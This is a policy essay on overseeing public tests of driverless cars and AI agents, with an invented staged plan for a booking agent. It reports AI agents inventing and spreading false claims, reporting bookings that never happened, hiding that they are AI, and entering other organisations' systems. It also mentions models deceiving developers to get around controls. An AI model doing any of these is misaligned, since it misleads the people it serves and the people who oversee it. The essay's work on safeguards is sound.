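The most useful change would be strict liability for harm that a public test causes to third parties, and a rule that the insurer pays first. Victims would have to prove only that the test caused their loss and how much they lost. For tests of AI agents, the law would have to cover reasonable cleanup costs, lost business and the cost of protecting people whose data the agent copied, because a rule limited to physical injury would exclude almost every known case. Legislators would have to make these changes, but they could do so before anyone works out how to price catastrophic risk.

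In some places, authorities that issue road permits could act sooner by making cover a condition of the permit. The amount should apply to each accident and rise with the official value of a life and the size and speed of the fleet. Where a statute fixes the amount, as in California, the legislature would have to change it. The developer should also have to keep its logs after an accident and give the relevant part to the injured person. If it loses or withholds them, the court should presume that the test caused the harm.

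The maximum-probable-loss method could set the amount of insurance for an agent test whose possible contacts are known, such as ten companies that have agreed to take part. It works poorly for an agent with unrestricted internet access, because nobody can list the people it might reach. A developer that cannot find an insurer for such a test should restrict the agent's access until an insurer will cover the test.

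Some victims will never find out whose agent harmed them. In Britain, motor insurers jointly fund the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people hit by uninsured or untraced drivers. AI developers could finance a similar fund through a levy on the hours their agents spend connected to the internet. Until a law requires this, a developer could publish a binding promise to pay the reasonable costs of any outsider its tests affect, with an address for claims. It could also notify victims without waiting for them to ask.

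## Reporting, investigating and stopping

When a test harms someone, the developer has to tell that person and the regulator, preserve the records and decide whether to continue. It has a motive to do all this slowly or incompletely, because it may lose its permit once the facts are known. But the victim can claim compensation only after learning whose test caused the harm, and the regulator can prevent a repeat only after learning what happened.

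### What Cruise told the authorities

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side collision, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at roughly 7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

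Another driver caused the first impact, but the dragging was the Cruise car's error. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about it before the company met officials the next day, according to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise later hired to investigate. The California DMV said that the video it saw at its meeting ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise did not mention any further movement. The department heard about the dragging from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October.

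Cruise maintained that it had shown the DMV the full video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel concluded that employees had tried to play it on a video call, that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it properly, and that nobody from Cruise then described the dragging aloud. The law firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that employees had intended to deceive anyone. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, which is harder to excuse because a poor connection cannot explain it.

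| Authority | Date | Action |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | October 2023 | Suspended the permits for commercial service and driverless testing |
| California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses taxi services | June 2024 | Penalty of $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | Penalty of $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports, with closer oversight |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | Criminal fine of $500,000 for a false report, in an agreement that deferred prosecution |

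The penalties totaled about $2.1 million, much less than Cruise reportedly paid the woman. The suspension hurt the company far more. Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country two days later and recalled 950 of them to change how the software responded to a collision. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business a year later.

### The federal crash-reporting order

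NHTSA fined Cruise under an order it first issued in 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and covers prototypes as well as cars on sale. It applies to a crash if the automation was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving systems | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
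| A death, a trip to hospital, an inflated air bag, or a blow to a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected road user | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Five days | No report |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |

The five days start when the company receives notice of the crash from any source, even a news story or complaint it has not checked. A company therefore cannot delay its report while it decides whether to believe the victim. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost up to $27,874 a day, so reporting one crash a month late could cost about $836,000. The maximum for a related series of violations is about $139 million.

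Earlier versions of the order required reports of the worst crashes within a day. The longer deadline gives engineers time to examine the data, but a regulator may hear about a dangerous fault four days later, while the rest of the fleet is still on the road. Another weakness is that companies must pass on new information that reaches them but do not have to look for it, as NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains.

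NHTSA publishes the reports in monthly data files, without the exact date of the crash or anyone's personal details. Companies may ask the agency to keep confidential the version of the automation, whether the car was within its operating limits, and the written account of what happened. These are among the most useful items for working out why a car hit somebody.

In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA responded to requests to make its order stricter. It declined to require mileage figures, reports of near misses or independent verification, but said it plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. It argued that verification would delay reports, and that it already checks the reports against police records, news stories and consumer complaints. It described the order as an early warning system and said it had not designed it for comparing companies.

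The argument about delay is sound for the first report but not for a check a month later. The refusal to collect mileage is harder to defend. NHTSA expects each report to take about two hours, and expects about 110 companies to spend a total of 19,208 hours a year on the whole scheme, or roughly 175 hours each. A company that runs a test fleet already knows how far its cars have driven, so adding that number would take very little time. Reporting near misses would take more work, since somebody would have to define them and search for them.

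### California's duties since April 2026

California collects some of what NHTSA leaves out. In January, the California DMV (2026) published the final draft of its testing rules, which require developers to send the state the full federal crash report by the federal deadlines. The state needs to get the report from developers because NHTSA says the law forbids it to share confidential parts, even with state governments. The DMV can also demand video and technical data, so it no longer has to rely on what a company chooses to show at a meeting.

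The draft adds three monthly reports, to start 120 days after the rules took effect:

- miles driven in automated mode
- system failures that made a safety driver take over
- occasions when a driverless car stopped and a person had to move it, including whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks

Since 1 July 2026, police have also been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when an automated car breaks a traffic law. The company must reply within 72 hours, according to Covington.

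The change has removed some information. The earlier rule, *Reporting Collisions* in the California Code of Regulations, required developers to report within ten days any collision from the vehicle's operation that damaged property or hurt someone. Under the federal criteria, a developer doesn't have to report a collision in which another driver scrapes its stationary test car and causes $600 of damage. Reports of system failures also replace disengagement reports, which the California DMV dropped because they included routine and precautionary takeovers and gave little insight into safety. The new reports cover only a "malfunction or degradation" that prevents the system from driving reliably. The software in Tempe was working as Uber had designed it when it misjudged Elaine Herzberg's path. If an attentive driver had braked in time, Uber could have argued under this rule that nothing had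 malfunctioned, so it had nothing to report.

The draft also requires each car to store its sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, and the developer to keep that data for three years. A minimum that covers only the time before a collision would have missed the most important part of the Cruise case, which happened after the car had stopped. A better rule would cover the time until someone has secured the scene and include the messages between the car and its remote staff.

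Under the draft, a driverless test car must be able to give its owner's or operator's details after a collision, as a human driver would. None of these rules requires the developer to explain to the injured person what went wrong.

### What an independent investigator adds

A company's report covers what the company has noticed and is willing to write down. An investigator with access to the records can also ask who knew about a fault, what earlier tests had shown and why nobody acted. In the Tempe case, the NTSB used such access to trace the crash to staffing and management.

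The NTSB can inspect a vehicle and issue subpoenas for documents and testimony. It also lets companies join an investigation as "parties" and supply engineers who understand the system. Lawyers and insurers may not fill that role, and a party may not release information from the investigation without permission. In 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla as a party to an inquiry into a fatal Autopilot crash after the company published its own account. But the agency investigates only a small share of road crashes, and it cannot fine a company, order a recall or stop a test.

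Quinn Emanuel had wide access to Cruise's records, interviewing 88 people and reviewing more than 200,000 documents. Its findings embarrassed Cruise, which was paying for the inquiry. However, Cruise chose the firm and could probably have kept the report private if public pressure had been weaker. A company that commissions its own inquiry can also define the question narrowly, as OpenAI did when it asked outside researchers to examine only one week of its agents' behaviour.

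Nobody has the NTSB's powers over tests of AI agents. An investigator would need the agents' complete logs, the instructions they received, the record of alerts and staff messages about them. The investigator should also be free to choose which period to examine.

### Publication and trade secrets

When a developer publishes its test data, other developers can check their own systems for the same faults, and researchers can calculate whether a self-driving car is safer than a human driver. Injured people can also compare their case with earlier ones, which may help them show that the developer knew of a danger.

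Developers object that the data can reveal how their systems work. In 2022 Waymo sued the California DMV to keep parts of its permit application secret, including details of how it analyses collisions and handles emergencies, and a judge let it do so. The concern is legitimate for raw sensor logs, because a competitor might use them to work out how far away a car can recognise a cyclist. A company that publishes more than its rivals may also look more dangerous than they do.

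The trade-secret objection is much weaker for the basic facts of a crash. Anyone on the pavement could have seen the Cruise car stop and then move off again, so that was never a trade secret. NHTSA told companies that the police and its own databases already make most of this kind of information public. A competitor would learn almost nothing about a car's design from knowing whether it was within its operating limits.

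A sensible rule would require companies to publish the time, place, speeds, injuries, software version and sequence of events, along with the miles driven. Regulators and investigators would receive the full logs, and the victim would receive the part about their own case. If every company had to publish the same items, none would be at a disadvantage for being open. With AI agents, a detailed account can also teach criminals how to repeat an attack, so the developer should tell the affected organisation immediately and publish the technical details only after that organisation has repaired the weakness.

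### How medical trials stop early

The people who run a trial usually want to finish it, so many large medical trials leave the judgement about stopping to an independent data monitoring committee. Its members are typically doctors and statisticians with no stake in the treatment. They meet at set points and can compare results between the groups, while the researchers and the sponsor usually do not know who received which treatment.

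The committee agrees in advance what evidence would justify stopping. Without such a rule, a committee that checks often enough will eventually get a false alarm. If a treatment has no effect and the committee checks the results five times, each time with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 14 per cent. Statisticians therefore require much stronger evidence at the early checks than at the last. Many committees also accept weaker evidence to stop for harm than to stop for benefit.

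Developers who are confident in their own product need an outside check, as a trial of drugs for irregular heartbeats shows. In the 1980s, doctors widely prescribed encainide and flecainide to people who had survived a heart attack, because they believed a steadier heartbeat would prevent deaths. The researchers who ran the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial also expected the drugs to help. By the time the trial stopped giving patients these drugs in 1989, 56 of the 730 patients taking them had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo.

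### A stopping rule for a public test

A public test seldom has a comparison group, but its plan can state a tolerable rate of harm and the number of events that would cast doubt on it. Suppose a plan for testing an AI agent tolerates one reportable harm per 1,000 runs, and three occur in the first 500. If the true rate is no higher than planned, the chance of this is small:

- The expected number of harms in 500 runs is 500 ÷ 1,000 = 0.5.
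- The chance of no harm is e^−0.5, or about 0.607.
- The chance of exactly one is 0.5 × 0.607, or about 0.303.
- The chance of exactly two is (0.5² ÷ 2) × 0.607, or about 0.076.
- These add up to 0.986, so the chance of three or more is about 0.014, or 1.4 per cent.

The test should therefore pause at the third harm, even if it occurs before run 500, because the calculation covers three harms at any point up to that run.

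The rule seldom stops a safe test, but it can be slow to stop a dangerous one. The table gives the chance of a pause within the first 500 runs:

| True rate of harm per 1,000 runs | Pause at the third harm | Pause at the second harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as planned) | 1.4% | 9% |
| 5 | 46% | 71% |
| 10 | 88% | 96% |

Under the three-harm rule, an agent five times as harmful as planned would complete its first 500 runs without a pause more than half the time. Pausing an agent usually causes little disruption, so the second harm is a better trigger for most tests, even though about one safe test in eleven would be paused unnecessarily. If the plan keeps the three-harm rule, it also needs limits for later runs. It could pause the agent at the third harm by run 500, the fourth by run 1,000 or the sixth by run 2,000. Together, these limits would interrupt a safe test at most about 5 per cent of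 the time.

These figures assume that runs fail independently, but copies of one agent may fail together. If they do, three harms from the same gap in the test environment are less surprising than the calculation suggests. The developer still has to close the gap before continuing. A death, a serious injury or the loss of a large amount of personal data should stop the test at once, regardless of how many harms have been counted.

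The plan must also specify who can restart the test. In medicine, the committee usually makes a recommendation and the sponsor decides. For a public test, the pause should be automatic, and someone outside the project should have to approve the restart. Otherwise, after every second harm, a developer could make a small change, call the result a new system and reset the count of harms to zero.

### What AI developers must report

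California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied to developers of the most powerful AI models since January 2026. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

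The definition is narrow. It covers the theft or alteration of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) or a loss of control over a model, but only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and is not known to have cost anything like $1 billion, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only under the last category, and could have disputed whether that category applied.

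The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) covers more incidents and sets shorter deadlines. It is voluntary, but OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Following it helps companies show that they meet their duty under the EU AI Act to report serious incidents without undue delay. Under the code, a company reports to the European Commission's AI Office within two days of learning that its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The company then sends updates until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

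| Rule | First report due | What the public sees | Must the developer tell the person harmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal crash order | Five days for serious crashes | Monthly data, partly redacted | No |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | An anonymous yearly summary, from 2027 | No |
| EU code of practice | Two to 15 days | No regular publication of incidents | No |

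Notifying the people harmed matters more for agents than for cars, because someone hit by a car usually already knows. The EU code requires the company to tell the regulator which person or group suffered the harm, but not to tell that person or group. OpenAI could therefore have met a five-day deadline by reporting the Medicare breach to the EU regulator, and still not have told Australia for weeks.

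Data protection law fills only part of the gap. It generally makes the organisation that holds personal data responsible for telling people affected by a breach. EU law gives that organisation 72 hours to inform the regulator, and California gives businesses 30 days to inform residents. Both periods start when the organisation learns of the breach, so a clinic that never noticed an agent in its booking system cannot warn its patients until the developer tells the clinic.

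A duty to notify outsiders directly would be simple to add. As soon as a developer had good reason to believe its agent had entered another organisation's system, it would have to contact that organisation by a route that reaches someone on duty. It would also have to follow up until a person replied. The message would list the times, the accounts used and the files touched, so that the victim could check its own records. Developers might worry about admitting liability before they know the facts. The law could address this by barring courts from treating a prompt notice as an admission of fault.

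### Evaluators inside the companies

Since the autumn of 2026, two developers have let outsiders work inside their organisations. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

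In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

Evaluators already working inside a company could see an ignored alert in the week it happens, while an investigator who arrives after an incident has to reconstruct what happened from whatever records survive. The evaluators can also learn which employees to ask. But the scope agreed with the company can leave out the team or test that goes wrong, and redactions meant to protect trade secrets can remove the details an outside organisation would need to recognise its own server in the report.

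Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. But bank examiners work for a public authority that can order the bank to change its conduct. METR can publish a criticism, but it has no legal power to stop a test, and its access depends on the company's consent. The access agreements would protect bystanders better if they let evaluators alert a regulator immediately and barred any redaction or delay of warnings to people whose systems an agent had entered.

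## A worked plan for testing an AI agent among strangers

This case is invented. Larkfield, a small American company, has built an AI agent that books and cancels appointments for its users. It wants to test the agent for eight weeks by having it phone or email 20,000 small businesses, such as hairdressers, garages and restaurants. Every cost and working time in the plan is an assumption.

The product is realistic. *Google's Ask Maps Starts Finding Appointments & Calling Businesses* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google has begun to offer a similar service. Calling is also cheap. *Meet Rachel* (Tech.eu, 2026) describes a voice agent that phoned more than 3,000 Irish pubs over one weekend to ask the price of a pint of Guinness, at a total cost of about €200. At that rate, 20,000 calls would cost about €1,300, so nearly all of Larkfield's budget can go on supervision and compensation.

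### Who is exposed

| Person | What could go wrong | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Business owner | The agent blocks a slot that nobody uses, or cancels the wrong booking | The owner, often only on the day |
| Employee who answers | Lost time, or blame for a mix-up | The employee |
| Another customer | Loses a slot, or finds their own appointment cancelled | The customer, on arrival |
| Person whose details are in the diary | An employee reads them out to the agent | Probably nobody |
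| Person with a wrongly listed number | Calls meant for a business | That person |

Larkfield's users have signed up for the test, so they are not third parties.

The test is certain to take up other people's working time, a total of 1,000 hours if each contact takes three minutes. In return, a business gets a customer or learns of an open slot in time to refill it. That holds only if every contact comes from a real user who wants an appointment, so Larkfield forbids invented requests.

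A 2021 study shows what can go wrong with invented requests. Researchers at Princeton and Radboud University sent websites automated emails that posed as customers' questions about privacy law. According to MediaPost's *Princeton Apologizes For Controversial 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study*, the emails did not name Princeton or mention research, and some recipients worried about lawsuits. Mayer, who led the study, stopped the emails, apologised, told recipients to ignore them, and deleted the replies. Princeton's ethics board had reviewed the methods beforehand and decided that the study was not human subjects research. Larkfield therefore needs a reviewer who will read the messages as a recipient would.

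### Stages and the compensation fund

Larkfield defines a harm as any mistake by the agent that costs a business or its customers money. It assumes each harm costs $2,000, about what a restaurant would lose if the agent wrongly cancelled a party of 25 who would have spent $80 each.

| Stage | Weeks | New contacts | Businesses | Upper bound after a clean stage | Harms in 20,000 contacts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
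| 1 | 1–2 | 500 | Agreed in advance | 0.6% | 120 | $240,000 |
| 2 | 3–5 | 2,500 | Strangers | 0.1% | 20 | $40,000 |
| 3 | 6–8 | 17,000 | Strangers | | | |

The bounds come from the rule of three. Larkfield makes no new contacts in weeks 2 and 5, because many mistakes are discovered only when the customer arrives. In the first two stages, the agent books only appointments within the next seven days.

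The second stage limits how many strangers face an agent with a short record. If Larkfield went straight from 500 contacts to the remaining 19,500, it would have to plan for about 117 harms at the upper bound. If it stops at 3,000 contacts, it exposes only 2,500 more businesses at that level of uncertainty, and the upper bound is 15 harms.

If the agent causes one harm during a stage, the stage takes longer. The 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.74, so Larkfield would need about 790 contacts to reach a bound of 0.6 per cent and about 4,740 to reach 0.1 per cent. The second target is strict, because an agent that harms only one business in 10,000 still has a 26 per cent chance of causing a harm within 3,000 contacts.

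Larkfield puts $240,000 into the fund before the first call, enough to pay for harm in nearly a quarter of the first 500 contacts. By its calculations, it could cut the fund to $40,000 after 3,000 clean contacts, or to $48,000 if it counts only the 2,500 strangers, since volunteers may be more patient. It keeps the full $240,000 because copies of an agent can all make the same mistake. In the last stage the agent makes about 1,133 contacts a day, and a faulty update that shifted every booking by an hour could cost $2.3 million in one day. Larkfield therefore releases contacts in batches of 100, and a supervisor checks ten from each batch before releasing the next. A fault in every booking would then cost at most $200,000, which the fund can cover. If a fault affected only one booking in ten, the ten checks would miss it about 35 per cent of the time, but it would cost only about $20,000 a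 batch.

Utah has used similar stages for an AI system that renews prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, requires doctors to check the first 250 renewals before they reach a pharmacy, the next 1,000 afterwards, and then 5 to 10 per cent each month. The agreement lists the rate at which doctors agree with the AI as a benchmark but gives no figure. For a later pilot with another company, Legion, the Utah Department of Commerce required more than 98 per cent agreement in the first stage and more than 99 per cent in the second.

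In the first five months of the Doctronic pilot, doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the AI's recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. That result would clearly fail Legion's standard, but without a number in the agreement, officials and the company could argue about whether it was good enough. To avoid that dispute, Larkfield writes its numbers down before the first call.

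### Calling businesses that have not agreed

Larkfield's staff write to businesses to recruit the first 500, and treat silence as refusal. They do not ask the rest for consent, because reading and answering a request would take about as long as the booking. The reviewer also has to accept that volunteers cannot show how an unprepared receptionist would react, because they expect the agent. Businesses that are not asked get notice, an opt-out and guaranteed payment instead.

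Mobile phones are an exception. In 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the federal robocall law, which generally requires prior consent for such calls to mobiles. Many sole traders use a mobile as their business line, so Larkfield checks each number and, if it is a mobile, emails the business unless it has agreed to calls.

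### Why the fund cannot cover a rare disaster

Suppose one contact in 20,000 leads to a disaster. For example, a helpful receptionist might email the agent a password for the booking software, which thousands of other salons also use, and the agent might log in and damage the records. Larkfield would have an 86 per cent chance (e^−0.15) of seeing no such disaster in its first 3,000 contacts, and a 57 per cent chance (1 − e^−0.85) of seeing at least one in the other 17,000. If 5,000 salons each lost $1,000, the losses would total $5 million, about 21 times the fund.

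The Utah pilot shows that a lack of reported incidents does not rule out such weaknesses. After about three months, nobody had reported a serious incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, but outside specialists who deliberately attacked the system had found possible vulnerabilities.

Larkfield deals with this danger by limiting what the agent can reach. It builds these limits into its phone and email systems, where the agent cannot change them:

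- The agent can contact only the numbers and addresses that staff have approved.
- It has no web browser, opens no links or attachments, and holds no passwords. A filter deletes any password from an incoming message, and staff tell the sender to change it.
- It cannot pay for anything, accept terms or give out more than the user's name and phone number.
- Each conversation starts with an empty memory, and copies cannot send each other messages.

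The last rule comes from the AI Village, the public experiment whose agents sent hundreds of emails. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* recounts that one agent treated a charity's refusal as an endorsement and told the others. They repeated and embellished the claim across dozens of emails. In another round, the agents' emails were accurate at first, but invented claims appeared after five to ten messages.

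These limits make the test less useful because the agent cannot deal with businesses that take bookings only online. Larkfield can test online booking separately, on a copy of the booking software with invented customers. Larkfield also buys $5 million of liability insurance for dangers it has not thought of.

### What the business hears

Every call begins with the same words:

> Hello, this is an automated assistant from Larkfield, which is testing AI booking. We're recording this call, and our staff may listen. I'd like to book a haircut for a customer. If you'd rather not get these calls, you can say "stop".

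This is close to Google's practice of telling people that a call is automated, who is behind it and that Google is recording it. The agent that phoned the Irish pubs confirmed that it was an AI only if somebody asked, and few people realised. Its creator also removed a line that repeated the price back, partly because it gave people time to become suspicious. One landlord later called the episode a good laugh, and asking the price of a pint does little harm. But a booking commits the business to something, so Larkfield's agent always repeats the day, time and name to let the employee correct any mistake.

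Emails open with the same information, and add a postal address and the name of an employee who will answer replies.

A business can opt out by saying "stop", pressing 9, replying to an email or using a web form. The request takes effect before the next contact, covers both phone and email, and never expires. Larkfield calls businesses only during their opening hours, and avoids calling restaurants at lunch and dinner. Google similarly lets businesses opt out during a call or in their settings, limits repeated calls for the same information, and avoids calling late at night or early in the morning.

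### The supervisors' workload

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes a Boston trial in which a doctor watched each of 100 patients' conversations with a medical chatbot live. The doctor would interrupt if there was a danger to the patient or others, if the AI caused serious distress, if there was possible clinical harm, or if the patient asked. No interruptions were needed. After each chat, the doctor corrected any errors with the patient. Because the trial covered only 100 conversations, the true rate of conversations needing interruption could still be as high as 3 per cent, so Larkfield borrows only the trial's method.

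In stage 1, a supervisor listens to every call, can take over at any moment, and approves every email. Each contact takes six minutes, including notes. To stay alert, supervisors listen for half an hour and then spend half an hour comparing bookings with the volunteers' diaries. In a seven-hour day, one supervisor can cover 35 contacts, so three can cover the day's 100 contacts.

Listening to everything in stage 3 would take 33 people. From stage 2, Larkfield therefore uses an automatic monitor, like the one in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), where a second AI model watches each conversation and pauses it if there are signs of a serious safety concern. The supervisors read transcripts instead, at two minutes each:

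| Stage | Contacts a day | Supervisors check | Checks a day | Supervisors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Every contact, live | 100 | 3 |
| 2 | 250 | Every transcript, the same day | 250 | 3 |
| 3 | About 1,133 | A tenth, plus an assumed 3% that the monitor flags | About 147 | 2 |

At the AI Village, staff must now approve messages to strangers before agents send them. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* explains that a message must offer substantial value to the recipient, because the agents often overestimated that value or ignored it. Replies to people who write first need no approval. In stage 1, Larkfield requires approval for these replies too, because the agent might agree to something it should not.

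### Complaints, pauses and telling victims

A fourth employee answers a complaints line whenever the businesses are open. Larkfield pays claims of up to $500 within five working days without asking for proof, and larger ones when the owner shows what the mistake cost. An owner who is unhappy with the answer can write to the outside reviewer. Utah's agreement also lets people complain outside the company, to the state office.

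The test pauses automatically after the second harm in any 500 consecutive contacts. An agent that harms only one business in 10,000 would have about an 8 per cent chance of triggering this rule during stage 3. Only the outside reviewer can restart the test.

The test stops the first time the agent contacts someone who has opted out, tries to use a password, or makes a promise that the user did not authorise. *Selling in the Wild*, a 2026 field trial of an AI sales agent, also allowed no unauthorised offers. The agent under test made none, and a general-purpose agent used for comparison made three. The trial also limited how far complaints, returns and cancellations could rise above the rates for customers who dealt with no agent. Cancellations, which ran at about 12 per cent, could rise by no more than half a percentage point. With only 500 bookings, chance alone could move such a rate by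 about three points either way, so Larkfield cannot test for so small a rise until later.

When staff learn that the agent has harmed a business, they phone the business within one working day, because an owner who hears on Thursday may still be able to fill an empty slot on Saturday. They then send a written account within five working days. If the agent has accessed a computer system or personal records, staff call immediately and keep calling until somebody answers. Larkfield also pays for the business to contact any affected customers.

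### Two ways the plan could fail

The first danger is that the agent reports bookings that do not exist. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found rates of this false success between 13 and 89 per cent, depending on the model. People on the phone may not notice the error. In 2,072 of the simulated calls in *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), the caller believed the goal had been met, but 1,122 of those calls (54 per cent) failed a check of the result.

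If Larkfield detected only half of the harms, 500 contacts with no detected harm would leave an upper bound of 1.2 per cent on the harm rate, or 240 harms and $480,000. Larkfield would see the problem in users' answers, because the app asks each user after the appointment whether the business was expecting them. Staff also phone 200 randomly chosen businesses at the end of stage 2. If one business in 100 had suffered a harm without reporting it, staff would have an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one such business.

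The second danger is that the opt-out list stops working, perhaps after a software update. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Turns On Assistant Calls For Local Businesses After Opting Out* (2019) reports that a consultant who had opted about 200 business locations out of Google's automated calls found them all opted in again. An owner who gets another call may hang up without complaining, so Larkfield can't rely on complaints to reveal the failure. It puts 20 of its own phone numbers on the list and has the system try to call them every morning. If any of them rings, Larkfield doesn't start the day's calls.

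### A reviewer's checklist

"Law" means a rule already applies somewhere to calls like Larkfield's. "Law elsewhere" means a rule applies to other kinds of test or product.

| The reviewer checks that | Status | Where it is law, or how far the law goes |
|---|---|---|
| The plan lists everyone the test can harm | Proposal | |
| The caller names the company responsible | Law | United States, for calls with an artificial voice |
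| The caller says that it is an AI | Law in part | EU, for AI products that talk to people; Utah, for some conversations with consumers |
| Owners agreed before the agent called a mobile | Law | United States |
| The caller says that the company is recording | Law | California and some other states, which require consent to record confidential calls |
| One opt-out covers calls and emails, and staff test it daily | Proposal | US law requires an opt-out in advertising emails |
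| An outsider approves each stage | Law elsewhere | Permits for test cars in California and Germany |
| Limits outside the agent control what it can reach | Proposal | |
| Supervisors have limits on hours and cases | Proposal | |
| Staff check results instead of trusting the agent's reports | Proposal | Utah requires similar checks by contract |
| The developer has money or insurance for claims | Law elsewhere | Test cars in California; US rocket launches |
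| Victims need not prove fault | Law elsewhere | German drug trials; listed automated cars in Britain |
| The plan fixes a pause rule, and an outsider controls the restart | Proposal | Many medical trials agree stopping rules in advance |
| Victims hear within one working day | Proposal | Data protection law covers only breaches of personal data |
| The developer keeps its records | Law elsewhere | Test cars in California |
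| Victims can see the records of their own case | Proposal | |
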